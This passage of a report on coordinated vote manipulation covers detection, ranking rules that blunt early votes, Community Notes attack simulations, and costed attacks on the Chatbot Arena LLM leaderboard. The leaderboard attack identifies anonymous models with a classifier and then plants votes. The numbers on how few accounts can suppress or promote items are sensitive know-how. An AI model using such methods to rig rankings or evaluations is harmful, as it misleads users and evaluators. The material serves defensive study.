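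This injection was easy to detect because it was so large. A 12-second gap between comments means little in a single thread, because if comments arrive at random at an average of one a minute, 18% will follow the previous comment within 12 seconds. Coincidence becomes implausible only when the same accounts produce such gaps on hundreds of posts.

### Vote records

A platform's operators can see which account cast each vote, when, and from what kind of connection. They can look for odd patterns in the votes on one item, or for accounts that keep voting together on different items.

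#### Five votes among forty

Suppose a post receives 40 votes in its first two hours, and five of them are planted upvotes. The platform could check the totals in three ways.

- **Number of votes.** Without the injection, the post would have had 35 votes. If votes follow a Poisson distribution, a post that averages 35 gets 40 or more by chance 22% of the time.
- **Share of upvotes.** If 28 of the 35 organic votes are upvotes, the planted votes raise the share from 80% to 82.5%. A set of 40 organic votes would reach that share 44% of the time.
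- **Timing.** If the planted votes all arrive in the same ten minutes, that period will have about eight votes. Even if 40 organic votes arrive at random over two hours, about 18% of posts will have a ten-minute period with at least eight.

None of these results would pass the usual statistical test, which requires a pattern to occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Real votes also come in bursts more often than the calculation assumes, for example when someone shares a link in a group chat, so innocent posts would look suspicious even more often.

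#### Accounts that vote together

Knowing which accounts voted is more informative than knowing the vote totals, provided the accounts act together repeatedly. In a hypothetical community with 2,000 voters and 1,000 posts a month, where each voter independently votes on 2% of the posts, a post gets 40 votes on average. About 120,000 of the two million possible pairs of voters will vote on at least two of the same posts by chance, but practically none will vote on ten of the same posts.

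Five accounts that voted together on ten posts would therefore be conspicuous. If they had voted together only once, their record would look like that of any other five of the 40 voters. Searching for whole groups is more sensitive than searching for pairs, but it still needs a repeated pattern. Technical links, such as a shared internet connection, can expose the accounts from the first vote, although members of one household or university may also share one.

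Real voters don't choose posts independently. Two fans of the same team will vote on many of the same posts, so a platform should compare suspicious accounts with others that have similar interests. Shirriff learned that Hacker News's voting-ring detector had once wrongly flagged an ordinary article.

Outsiders can test vote detection only by planting votes and checking which ones the platform still counts. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues came closest to this by buying fake engagement, but they did not test Reddit or measure how much of the engagement platforms excluded in the first hour.

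### Votes removed too late

Deleting a planted vote doesn't delete the organic votes it helped to attract. Suppose one reader in 100 upvotes a post. In a low position, 1,000 people would see it and it would gain 10 upvotes. If five planted votes lift it to a position where 4,000 people see it, it would gain 40.

With the author's own point, the post now has 46 points. The platform then identifies and removes the five planted votes, which leaves 41. Under Reddit's old "hot" rule, the removal lowers the post's ranking as much as 37 minutes of extra age would. The post would have had 11 points without the injection, and its remaining advantage over that score is equivalent to being seven hours newer, so most of the planted votes' effect remains after they are removed.

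Detecting an injection after the fact is still useful because the platform can stop the accounts from being used again. But the best evidence of coordination accumulates over days or weeks, while a post's position may settle within an hour or two. To prevent redirection, the platform has to discount suspicious votes before they affect the ranking, or delay counting them until it has checked them.

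Comments can also be detected too late. Reddit took up to two weeks to ban most of the Zurich accounts. By then, most of the eventual readers had probably already seen the comments, and hiding a comment doesn't undo its effect on those readers or remove their replies.

### What Reddit's figures count

On 6 July 2026 Reddit published figures on its use of AI against spam. Open Magazine's *Algorithm against Algorithm* quotes the company as "Catching ~25K net new spammy posts and comments a day" and blocking 23 million views of spam a day. "Net new" presumably means items its older systems would have missed. Reddit also said it had removed almost 2 million inauthentic votes on posts per day over the previous three months, according to Social Media Today. PPC Land describes these votes as revoked, which implies that users had already cast them, so an auditor should ask how long the votes counted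 before Reddit removed them.

Reddit also said that users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20%, but press accounts differ on the comparison period. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) compares the first quarter of 2026 with the same quarter a year earlier. Chen (2026), in *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*, reports a fall from the previous three months. The difference is large, because a 20% fall every quarter would compound to a 59% fall over a year.

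A rise in detected spam can mean better detection or more spam. Social Media Today took the 23 million blocked views as a sign that inauthentic activity had increased significantly. According to The Star, Reddit attributed the growth in detected spam to more effective tools, not to any meaningful increase in spam.

Neither reading gives the miss rate. If Reddit removes 2 million fake votes a day, it may be catching 95% of 2.1 million or 20% of 10 million. The first would leave about 100,000 fake votes in the rankings, and the second would leave 8 million. The fall in exposure has a similar weakness, because a platform can count views only of the spam it has recognised, unless it also checks a random sample of everything else.

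Reddit also reported cutting false positives by more than 40%. In the base-rate example, a 40% cut would lower the share of real users wrongly flagged from 2% to 1.2% and raise the share of flags that are correct from 32% to 44%. But without the starting rate, nobody outside Reddit can calculate how many real users it still flags by mistake.

A large number of removed accounts is also weak evidence that a platform detects small injections. Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day, according to PPC Land, and most are probably ordinary spammers that are easy to recognise. A platform could catch nearly all of those and still miss most groups of five accounts.

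Volunteer moderators made more than half of Reddit's removals in the second half of 2025, according to TechCentral.ie's *Reddit deploys AI in fight against manipulation by bots* (2026). Moderators know their communities and may notice a comment that sounds wrong, but they can't see who voted, so only Reddit's own staff and software can investigate an injection made up entirely of votes.

### Measuring what a detector misses

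A platform can estimate its miss rate by adding simulated injections to a copy of its vote log, much as Antonakaki and Ioannidis added campaigns to real Telegram data. In each trial, the platform adds five fake votes to a random post in the copy, runs its detector, and records whether the detector finds them and how long it takes. After 100 trials, the estimated miss rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

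The result depends on how realistic the simulated accounts are. Accounts with no history would make the detector look better than it is. It is safer to give the simulated accounts histories like those of planted accounts the platform has caught, though even these will be easier to detect than accounts it has never found.

Checking a random sample of unflagged accounts avoids that bias but takes a lot of work. In the base-rate example, the detector misses five planted accounts among about 9,700 that it doesn't flag. Investigators who examined 1,000 of the unflagged accounts would have about a 42% chance of finding at least one of the five.

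A third method compares two detectors that use different evidence, such as comment timing and vote records, to estimate how many planted accounts both missed. Suppose one finds 100 planted accounts, the other finds 80, and investigators confirm them all. If 40 accounts are on both lists, the second detector has found 40% of the first one's accounts. If it finds the same share of all planted accounts, there are about 200 in total. Together the detectors found 140, so they missed about 60. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

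The method works only if the two detectors' errors are independent. If both tend to miss quiet accounts, they will flag too many of the same accounts, and the estimate of missed accounts will be too low. The platform should treat that estimate as a minimum and use the simulated injections to measure how the catch rate changes between groups of 5, 20 and 50 accounts.

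## Choosing a ranking that early votes sway less

Removing planted votes after a post's rank has settled undoes little of their effect. A forum can limit the damage in advance by choosing a ranking that gives the first few votes less weight. But such a ranking usually discounts honest early votes too, so good new posts take longer to rise.

The table shows how each change affects herding, the position effect and the planted votes themselves.

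| Change | Herding | Position effect | Planted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide early scores | Stops while scores are hidden | Remains | Count in full |
| Show new items in random order | Remains if scores are visible | Stops until ranking begins | Count once ranking begins |
| Require a minimum number of votes | Remains | Starts later | Count in full once the item qualifies |
| Shrink small samples | Remains | Weaker at first | Each early vote moves the item less |
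| Weight votes by record | Remains, unless the displayed score uses the weights | Weaker | Count less if the accounts have no record |
| Correct for position and herding | Discounted afterwards | Discounted afterwards | May count more than other votes |

### Hiding early scores

Reddit moderators can hide the score of each new comment for up to a day, which stops herding but leaves the position effect.

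Tausczik and Cupani (2020), in *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit*, compared 68 matched subreddits about software development and data science, some with visible scores and some with hidden ones. Communities that hid scores had more contributions, both good and bad, but fewer that took real effort, such as comments containing code. Tausczik and Cupani had expected hidden scores to draw attention away from early comments and lengthen discussions, but found little or no evidence of this. One possible reason is that early comments kept their high positions. Moderators chose whether to hide scores, so the two groups may have differed in ways the matching missed.

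Hiding scores also takes away feedback that users value. Tildes, a small discussion site, hid the vote counts on comments for just over a week and then asked for opinions in *Comment vote counts are now visible again*. Some users said they judged comments more independently and felt less urge to write an angry reply to a popular comment they disliked. Others missed knowing whether anyone had read what they wrote, and one said the site had felt "more lonely and vacant". Several suggested showing authors their own counts while hiding them from everyone else, which would keep most of the feedback without the herding. Another proposal, to stop the displayed count at 10, would do little against a small injection that raises a score from 1 to 5.

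A forum can also hide scores until an item has enough votes. *When Sheep Shop* (2018), which found clear herding on the two most prominent beer-rating sites, suggests hiding a product's ratings until it has at least ten, so that the first ten are independent. Most Reddit posts get few votes, so many would never show a score under this rule. Planted votes would also help a post reach the threshold sooner, so its inflated score would appear while it still had few organic votes. A fixed delay avoids this because extra votes can't shorten it.

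*LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* proposes a milder change: printing the score below a comment so that people read the text first. This would take almost no work, but no one has directly tested how much herding it would prevent.

### Random order for new items

Reddit's contest mode shuffles the comments in a thread, hides their scores and collapses replies, according to *Contest Mode*, a proposal for a similar feature in the forum software Discourse. While it is on, votes cause neither herding nor a position effect. *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019) mentions that the subreddit r/AmItheAsshole tried contest mode on all new posts and found that it improved discussion. This was the community's own small study, so it is weak evidence that contest mode helps.

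According to the same article, comments posted after others have become popular rarely collect the roughly 25 votes they need to compete. A forum could help these late comments by reserving one place near the top for new comments and showing a different one there on each page view, without shuffling the whole thread.

However, random exposure shows readers more poor material, and it takes many views to identify the good items. Suppose 1% of readers upvote an ordinary post and 1.5% upvote a better one. Each post would need about 7,700 views for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% level. Only a busy community can supply that many views.

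Planted votes still count in full once ranking begins, even if posts are first shown in random order. If a forum shows every new post to 200 readers before ranking it, an ordinary post will get about two upvotes. Five planted votes would raise its total to seven, making it look three and a half times as popular as it is. Random order therefore works best when combined with a rule that gives small numbers of votes less influence.

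### Waiting for votes and shrinking small samples

The simplest such rule is a minimum vote count. If a post needs ten votes to enter the main list, one or two planted votes won't get it there. But planted votes count towards the ten, so the rule only raises the number of accounts a manipulator needs. It also delays honest posts, and in a quiet community many will never qualify.

Shrinkage has a similar effect without a sharp cut-off. The forum ranks each item as if it already had some votes at the average score, so the first real votes change its rank less. The Wilson bound also discounts small samples, but it starts new items near the bottom, whereas shrinkage starts them near the average.

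Suppose a forum where 80% of votes are upvotes ranks comments by their share of upvotes after adding 20 imaginary votes to each, 16 of them up. A new comment starts at 80%. Five planted upvotes would raise it to 84%, while a single downvote instead would lower it only to 76%. A new comment needs 15 upvotes and no downvotes to pass one that 90 of 100 voters liked. Without the imaginary votes, one upvote would be enough, because it would give the new comment a score of 100%.

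A forum that ranks posts with Reddit's old "hot" rule could add a fixed number of points to each post's score before taking the logarithm. The table shows how much newer a post would then have to be to make up for lacking four upvotes.

| Score before | No added points | 10 added points | 50 added points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7 hours | 1.7 hours | 25 minutes |
| 10 | 1.8 hours | 59 minutes | 21 minutes |
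| 100 | 13 minutes | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |

Adding ten points to every post's score cuts the value of four upvotes on a new post by four fifths, but hardly changes their value on a post with 100 points. A new post would then need 44 upvotes to gain the 8.7 hours that four used to provide. The leads of competing posts also shrink, so a new post may need fewer than 44 upvotes to pass one that it could previously pass with four.

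The added points also discount the votes of four real readers who like a new post. With 50 added points, the list would be sorted almost entirely by time until posts had dozens of votes, which would make voting nearly pointless in a small community. So an operator should choose the number of added points separately for each community, by replaying its vote log with several values.

### Weighting votes

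A forum can also give some votes more weight than others. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) estimate how closely each rater's past ratings track quality and give more weight to raters with a good record. They report that this sensitivity to quality is a real and stable trait. They aim to get reliable results from fewer ratings and to weaken simple attacks.

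Records help most against new accounts and less against accounts that have voted sensibly for months before taking part in an injection. They also put honest newcomers at a disadvantage, and they may penalise people who hold minority views if the forum measures quality by agreement with past results.

A ranking can also give recent votes more weight than old ones. *Analytical and Empirical Study of Herding Effects in Recommendation Systems* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) models a site where each new rating combines the rater's own opinion with the displayed rating. It proves that a finite number of fake ratings doesn't change where the average eventually settles, as long as raters don't completely copy the displayed rating, but herding slows the recovery.

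Suppose fake ratings among a product's first ten leave its average one star too high. If later raters ignored the average, the expected error would fall to 0.1 stars by the hundredth rating. If the displayed average made up 40% of each new rating, it would fall only to 0.25 stars. Xie and colleagues estimated herding of about that strength from ratings on Amazon (37%) and TripAdvisor (42%).

Weighting each rating by its position, so that the tenth counts ten times as much as the first, would cut the remaining error in this example from 0.25 to about 0.07 stars. Xie and colleagues found that a suitable weighting of this kind would speed up recovery by 41% on Amazon and 62% on TripAdvisor. Too much weight on recent ratings slows recovery again, because the average then depends on only a few people's ratings.

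This method also gives late fake ratings more influence. With the weights in the example, the hundredth rating counts for about 2% of the average instead of 1%. The products and hotels in the data also had at least 2,000 ratings each, while a typical forum post disappears from view after a few votes. Weighting by recency is therefore more useful for guides, reviews and other items that people keep finding for months.

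### Correcting votes for position and herding

Instead of changing what voters see, a forum can try to work out afterwards how they would have voted under equal conditions. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, do this for answers on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They model the chance that a vote is an upvote as

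chance of an upvote = *S*(*q* + *λR* + *νL* + *β* / (1 + *D*))

where *S* is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The answer's quality is *q*, *R* summarises how positive its earlier votes were, *L* is its length relative to other answers and *D* is its place in the list. The method estimates *q* for each answer from the order in which its votes came, together with *λ* and *β*, which measure how strongly the community responds to earlier votes and to position. It then calculates how people would have voted if earlier votes and position had not differed between answers.

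Two small examples show what the correction does. In one, answers A and B each receive three upvotes, but A is always in first place and B in second. The method rates B slightly higher, at 0.486 against 0.466, because upvotes are harder to get in second place. In the other example, A receives three upvotes and then three downvotes, while B's six votes alternate. Both end with a score of zero, but A gets the lower rating, −0.146 against −0.118, because its downvotes went against a clear majority of upvotes.

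Liu and colleagues tested the method on 120 communities. They had no true measure of quality, so they used the sentiment of comments on each answer and a helpfulness score from the language model GPT-4o. For either measure, the corrected ranking matched it more closely than both raw votes and an earlier correction method did in about three quarters of communities. The agreement was still weak. In the politics community, the rank correlation with GPT-4o's scores rose from 0.08 for raw votes to 0.26, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

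The method depends on strong assumptions. It uses only the votes people cast, so it leaves out people who read an answer without voting. It also assumes that position, earlier votes and length are the only visible features that need correcting for.

Liu and colleagues did not test the correction against planted votes, and it could make those votes more powerful. It gives more weight to upvotes on items low in the list, where a new item receives its planted votes. The method leaves out each answer's first vote, but it would count the next four. It can discount the organic upvotes that follow once the item has risen. A forum should therefore filter suspicious votes before applying the correction.

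### A ranking with a guarantee against fake users

None of these methods limits the total harm that a given number of fake accounts can do. *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* (Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues, 2020) proves such a limit for an online shop that shows *n* products to *T* visitors, one visitor at a time. A real visitor reads down the list, clicks on the first acceptable product and leaves, though some give up sooner. Up to *F* visitors are fake and may click or not click as they like, and the shop can't tell them apart from real ones. The goal is to lose as few real clicks as possible compared with the best order.

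Golrezaei and colleagues show that the loss of standard learning algorithms can grow in proportion to *T* even when the number of fakes is proportional only to the square of log *T*, a tiny share of visitors when *T* is large. Making a good product look bad does more damage than making a bad one look good. An overrated product is ranked high, where real visitors soon correct the estimate, but an underrated one drops out of view and never gets the clicks that would restore it. The same seems to happen to downvoted comments on Reddit.

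Their first algorithm, Fake-Aware Ranking, requires the shop to know *F*, or at least an upper limit on it. For each visitor, it goes through these steps:

1. It counts how many visitors have looked far enough down the list to see each product (*η*) and what share of them clicked on it (*r*).
2. It gives each product a margin of error, *w* = √(ln(2*n*²*T*²) / *η*) + *F* / *η*. The square root allows for chance, and *F* / *η* is the most that *F* fake visitors could have distorted the click rate.
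3. It records product *j* as better than product *i* only if *r* minus *w* for *j* is at least as high as *r* plus *w* for *i*. Even the lowest plausible rate for *j* is then no worse than the highest plausible rate for *i*.
4. It fills the list from the top. Each place goes to a product that has no recorded superior still waiting for a place. If several qualify, the one that the fewest visitors have seen goes first.

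The last step prevents lock-in, because a product can't stay out of sight just because its first few visitors didn't click. With high probability, the algorithm never records a worse product as better. The total loss is at most proportional to

*n*²*F* + the sum, over all pairs of products, of log(*nT*) / (difference in click rate)

so each extra fake visitor adds a limited amount, and the rest grows only with the logarithm of the number of visitors.

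The guarantee requires a lot of data. Suppose there are ten products and 100,000 visitors, and 20% of those who see one product click on it, compared with 10% for another. With no fakes, the algorithm needs about 11,300 views of each product before it records which is better. Allowing for 50 fakes raises that to 13,300, and allowing for 500 raises it to 27,700.

The second algorithm, Fake-Oblivious Ranking with Cross-Learning, doesn't need *F* as an input. It runs several learners side by side and assigns each visitor to one at random, with about half going to the first learner, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on. The later learners get few fake visitors, so their conclusions are more reliable but come slowly. The algorithm therefore shares their conclusions with the busier learners, and speeds up the later learners by giving them a small, weighted share of the busier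 learners' data. If a learner's conclusions contradict one another, for example by putting A above B and B above A, the algorithm drops that learner and any busier ones. The loss is still limited, but less tightly, to roughly *F* × log *T* for a fixed set of products.

Golrezaei and colleagues simulated 2 million visitors, about 20,000 of them fake and concentrated near the start. A standard algorithm quickly settled on a wrong order and kept it. Both new algorithms eventually found the right order, and the one that wasn't given *F* lost fewer clicks. Early on, both did worse than the standard algorithm because they were still gathering evidence.

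The guarantee is weaker for forums than for this shop. The shop's products and their appeal stay the same, while a forum gets new posts every few minutes, few of which will ever have 11,000 views. The guarantee also covers the total loss over all visitors, so it doesn't ensure that any particular post is ranked correctly during its first hour. The algorithm suits lists that last, such as recommended communities or answers to common questions. For a fast feed, only the margin for fake votes and the preference for items that few people have seen are worth borrowing.

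### Bridging-based ranking on X

Bridging-based ranking rewards approval from people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is Community Notes on X, where users write notes that add context to misleading posts. Other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and X shows the note publicly if it scores high enough. Meta has adopted the same algorithm. The algorithm uses the score only to decide whether to display a note, but a forum could use the same score to order comments.

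The main part of the algorithm explains each rating as

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, *i*ᵤ is how generous this rater is, and *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is. The algorithm uses the ratings to place the rater (*f*ᵤ) and the note (*f*ₙ) on a single scale of viewpoints. If a rater at +0.8 approves of a note at +0.5, the model attributes 0.4 of the rating, the product of the two positions, to their shared viewpoint. For a rater at −0.8 the product is −0.4, so approval from that side mostly has to come from the note's own helpfulness. X publishes a note when *i*ₙ is at least 0.40 and *f*ₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, provided it passes some further checks.

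#### Why few ratings are not enough

When X fits the model, it applies a penalty that keeps *i*ₙ low until there is enough evidence. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that this is equivalent to starting every note with about nine imaginary ratings of zero:

*i*ₙ = average × *k* / (*k* + 8.97)

The note has *k* real ratings, and "average" is the average of the part of each rating that raters' generosity and viewpoint don't explain. The formula again shrinks the score, but towards zero instead of the average. If the unexplained part averages 0.6, the note scores 0.21 after five ratings and 0.32 after ten, and reaches 0.40 only at the eighteenth.

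Many good notes never get that far. About 530,000 unpublished notes passed every other main check in Laprevotte's reconstruction of the algorithm, and a third of them had an average high enough for publication but too few ratings. Among those at least 180 days old, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after the first day. Only 9% of all notes are published, on average 26 hours after the post they correct. By then, most people who will see the post have already seen it.

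#### How many accounts change the result

Laprevotte also simulated attacks on the reconstruction, using 10,000 pending notes and 10,000 published ones. The table shows the share of notes whose status changed after a group of new accounts rated them.

| New accounts | Pending notes promoted | Published notes suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 13.6% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 48.4% |
| 10 | 32.1% | 69.1% |
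| 20 | 69.5% | 84.9% |

The imaginary ratings protect well against promotion by five accounts but poorly against ten. They don't protect published notes at all, since many score only just above the threshold. In the reconstruction, the median published note scored 0.416. Suppose that such a note has 57 ratings, the median for X's published notes, and that its raters would give an average note 0.2. Two "not helpful" ratings would then lower its score to 0.398, just below the threshold.

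A good record made accounts better at suppressing notes. One established account suppressed 24.4% of published notes and five suppressed 66.4%, but five promoted only 4.0% of pending notes.

These percentages are not success rates for attacks on X today. The version Laprevotte used for the attacks passed only about 60% of the notes that X's main scorer published, and it left out some of X's filters and newer scoring methods. In *Gaming Consensus* (2026), Selvam, Baxter and colleagues found from X's historical data that fewer than ten ratings could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold. They report that X has since introduced countermeasures.

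*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations that bad raters making up 5–20% of all raters could suppress helpful notes they targeted. Laprevotte counted the accounts rating a single note, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

Bridging would also suit some forums better than others, because it needs a steady disagreement that divides the voters, as in politics, and enough votes from each side. A community about bread baking may have no such division, and a quiet one may have too few votes.

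### Promotion, suppression and speed

Lowering a threshold makes it easier to promote a bad item, and raising it makes it easier to suppress a good one. Laprevotte's proposed alternative for Community Notes shows how hard this tradeoff is to avoid. It would publish a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on both support and opposition from each side, as those of five notes X has already published. The note would also have to qualify after one more strongly opposing rating. X's existing rule would remain in use alongside the new one.

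To make promotion harder, Laprevotte also tested a rule that a note must still qualify after its one or two strongest supporting ratings are removed. The table compares these versions under attack by established accounts.

| Rule | Extra notes published | Median time gained | Promoted by five accounts | Suppressed by one account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rule alone | None | None | 4.0% | 24.4% |
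| With the proposed rule | 35,945 | 0.9 hours | 17.7% | 5.6% |
| Without the strongest supporter | 19,927 | 0.2 hours | 11.9% | 8.3% |
| Without the two strongest supporters | 10,141 | None | 7.0% | 13.3% |

The proposed rule publishes more notes sooner and protects them better against suppression, but it also lets five accounts promote more than four times as many pending notes. Each extra safeguard against promotion reduces the gains in speed, number of notes and resistance to suppression. Readers whom X had asked to rate randomly chosen notes also liked the added notes slightly less, with 86% of ratings favourable, compared with 91% for the notes X published.

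An operator therefore has to decide which failure would do more harm. On a forum for medical questions, a planted comment that reaches the top could injure someone, so slow promotion is worth the delay. On a forum where residents criticise their local government, it may be more important to stop a few accounts from burying a complaint. Such a forum could guarantee every new post a minimum number of views, regardless of downvotes.

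For most quiet communities, I would not start with bridging or a full correction model, because both need more votes than such communities have.

Adding a few points to every score, hiding scores for the first few hours and reserving a rotating slot for new posts take less work to implement. Together they weaken both herding and the position effect.

### Testing a change with randomised votes

An operator can replay old votes to see how a new rule would have moved past posts, but needs a live test to measure how readers react to the new order. Smithsonian Magazine notes that Muchnik and colleagues planted their votes in partnership with the news site, so an operator can run such an experiment openly with researchers. The test could follow Glenski and Weninger in adding each vote after a random delay.

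The operator should randomly assign each community to the old or new ranking rule for a week, then switch it to the other. Whole communities have to switch because posts in one list compete with each other, so half of them can't be ranked by each rule. Within each community, a random half of the participating posts would receive four test upvotes at random moments in their first hour, and the rest would receive none. The new rule works if the test votes make less difference under it than under the old one.

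The main measurement should be the share of posts that reach a much more visible position. Suppose 5% get there without test votes under either rule, and four test votes raise that to 36% under the old rule but only 20% under the new one. The operator would then need about 150 posts in each of the four groups for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. In practice, the operator will need more, because posts in the same community tend to do well or badly together.

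The test also has to measure the new rule's drawbacks. The operator can record how long posts without test votes take to reach the same position, and ask randomly chosen readers to rate posts without seeing their scores or positions. If those readers like the top posts less than before, the new rule has made the front page worse, even if it reduces the influence of early votes.

**Consent.** Before the test, the operator should get the moderators' agreement and have an independent ethics board review the plan. It should then announce the dates and purpose to each community, include only posts whose authors have opted in, and let readers choose a list ranked without the test votes. It can keep secret which posts are in the test until the test ends. The test should exclude posts about elections, medical advice, emergencies or people in distress. Testing whether early votes can suppress a post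 requires downvotes, which can hurt an author, so the operator should downvote only posts that volunteers have written for the test.

The operator should label every test vote in its database and remove it after a fixed period, such as two hours. Test votes should never count towards an author's karma. The operator should also exclude test votes, and organic votes on test posts, from the data that trains its recommendation and detection systems. The organic votes that the test votes attracted will remain, because nobody can tell exactly which ones they are. The operator can partly make up for this by giving extra exposure to posts that lost places during the test. Afterwards, it should tell the authors which posts received test votes, and publish the results even if the new rule fails.

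## Checking who may vote and comment

Even a cautious ranking rule counts planted votes, so a forum may also want to limit who can vote. Most such limits require more money, time or effort for each account, which works well against someone who needs thousands of accounts but much less well against someone who needs 5 to 10 and can prepare them slowly.

| Measure | What it stops | What a small, patient group can still do | Cost to newcomers and anonymous users |
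|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum account age | Accounts created for the occasion | Wait | No vote at first |
| Minimum reputation | Accounts that have contributed nothing | Contribute normally first | Quiet members may never get a vote |
| Rate limits | Mass voting and posting | Cast one vote per account | Small, unless the limit is tight |
| Bot labels | Confusion about openly run bots | Go without a label | None |
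| Human check on suspicion | Software that nobody attends to | Have a person pass the check | Wrongly flagged users must verify or lose access |
| Proof of personhood | One person holding many accounts | Recruit one person per account | People who can't or won't enrol are shut out |
| Volunteer moderation | Comments that strike regulars as odd | Vote without commenting | Delays and mistaken removals |

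### Age and reputation thresholds

An age threshold blocks accounts created at short notice, for example to influence a thread about breaking news, but not accounts that are already old enough. A reputation threshold is harder to meet because other users have to approve of something the account wrote, but LLMs have made acceptable comments easy to produce. The accounts in the Zurich experiment together earned over 10,000 karma.

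Thresholds also exclude real voters, which can make an injection easier. In the earlier illustration of a mid-sized community, a post gets 10 organic votes and needs 20 to reach a more visible place. If a fifth of real votes come from accounts below a new threshold, the post gets 8 votes and needs 16, so the gap shrinks from 10 votes to 8. If half of planted votes count and readers don't respond to them, closing the gap takes 16 planted votes instead of 20.

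The threshold helps only if it blocks a larger share of planted votes than of real ones, which in this example means more than a fifth of the planted votes. An operator can use the vote log to measure the share of real votes it blocks, and can estimate the share of planted votes it blocks from accounts the forum has already caught, though those were probably easier to stop than the ones it missed.

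A threshold that seems low can still exclude many newcomers. The median asker in the experiment by Wachs and colleagues had just enough points to upvote on Stack Overflow, so raising the requirement by one point would have barred at least half of the askers from upvoting.

A stricter threshold for downvotes is easier to justify, because early downvotes hurt Reddit comments far more than early upvotes helped them. Hacker News lets users downvote comments only once they have enough karma. Newcomers can still upvote, but a manipulator has to invest more in each account before it can downvote.

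### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how often an account can vote or comment. It would have stopped the four accounts that flooded Moltbook. But it barely affects eight accounts that each cast one vote on one post, or three accounts that each write one hostile comment.

Loose limits have little effect on ordinary users, many of whom rarely comment, but tighter limits are riskier because a forum that slows down its most active commenters will lose much of its conversation.

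Limiting new accounts' votes on each post works better against small injections than limiting the votes of each account. For example, a forum could count at most two votes from accounts less than a month old during a post's first two hours, and add the rest afterwards. In the small community from the earlier illustration, where a post needs three extra votes, new accounts alone could not close the gap in those two hours. Posts that real newcomers like would have to wait two hours for some of their votes. Older accounts would escape the limit, so it is best seen as a milder age threshold that lets newcomers vote from the first day but stops them from deciding a ranking together.

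### Chatbot Arena's defences

Chatbot Arena, which ranks LLMs by public vote, is one of the few sites whose operators have published how their defences affect an attacker's costs. Visitors enter a prompt, vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models, and then learn which models wrote them. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), researchers from Google and several universities worked with the site's developers to estimate how many planted votes would change the ranking. They only simulated the attack, using records of 1.7 million real votes.

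The attacker first has to recognise the target model from its anonymous answers, which a simple text classifier did with about 95% accuracy. Moving one of the top five models by a single place then took between 163 and 3,125 votes. Moving one of five models near the bottom took 126 to 259, because they had received far fewer real votes, and quiet forums are vulnerable for the same reason.

The attacker also has to enter many prompts that bring up the wrong models. Raising the model in 129th place by four places took 381 votes but 24,000 prompts. The researchers write the cost of such an attack as

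cost = ⌈*N* / *m*⌉ × *account* + *N* × *action* + *classifier*

where *N* is the number of actions (prompts or votes), *m* is how many actions the site allows per account, and the other terms are the prices of an account, an action and the classifier. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of accounts. Without defences, one account is enough and actions are almost free, so the total is roughly the price of the classifier, $440.

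Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and its developers were adding logins and CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be hard for software. Logins raise the price of an account, rate limits lower *m*, and CAPTCHAs raise the price of an action. The researchers also suggest ignoring or discounting votes on previously used prompts. An attacker would then need a new prompt and a new classifier each time, at about $2.20. The 24,000 prompts in the example would cost $53,000, or 120 times the cost without defenses. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 206,000 prompts, which would cost about $453,000, a thousandfold increase.

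Little of this increase would carry over to a forum. An attacker there doesn't have to identify anonymous answers or submit prompts, so almost the only cost left is the accounts. Eight accounts at the average US price of $0.26 for phone verification cost about $2. If a stricter check raised the price to $20 per account (an invented figure), eight would cost $160 and 10,000 would cost $200,000. Both costs rise by the same proportion, but the rise is likely to matter only to the larger operation. Accounts that aren't removed can also vote on other posts, which lowers the cost per post.

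Rate limits also slow manipulation more on Chatbot Arena than on a forum, because it takes many more actions. At 20 prompts per account per day, 100 accounts would need twelve days to send 24,000 prompts. The same limit wouldn't delay eight forum votes. The researchers suggest setting the limit from the behavior of ordinary users, for example at the median, but that would restrict about half of them.

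They also tested whether voting patterns could reveal attackers. The test compares a user's choices with those of typical users and flags anyone whose record would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. It caught simulated attackers who voted at random whenever their target wasn't involved, but not those who followed the public ranking. Publishing a slightly altered ranking exposed the second group too but, like Reddit's blurred scores, it gives honest users less accurate information in order to mislead a few dishonest ones. A 1% threshold would also flag about 100 of every 10,000 honest users. The researchers acknowledge that a rich enough attacker could hire people to vote, which is almost impossible to prevent.

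### Reddit's human checks

On 25 March 2026 Steve Huffman announced a policy for Reddit under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) lists its four parts: labels for permitted bots, continued removal of spam, human verification for suspicious accounts, and better tools for reporting bots.

Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit requests verification when it detects signs of automated posting or other bot-like behavior, and may restrict accounts that don't pass. Most users will never see a request. The first verification methods were passkeys and Face ID, and Reddit was also considering World ID, which scans people's faces with a device called an orb. Age-verification laws may require government ID in the UK, Australia and some US states, though Slashdot's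 *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) reports that Reddit would rather avoid it. Reddit CEO Steve Huffman says the aim is to confirm that a person is behind the account, "not who that person is".

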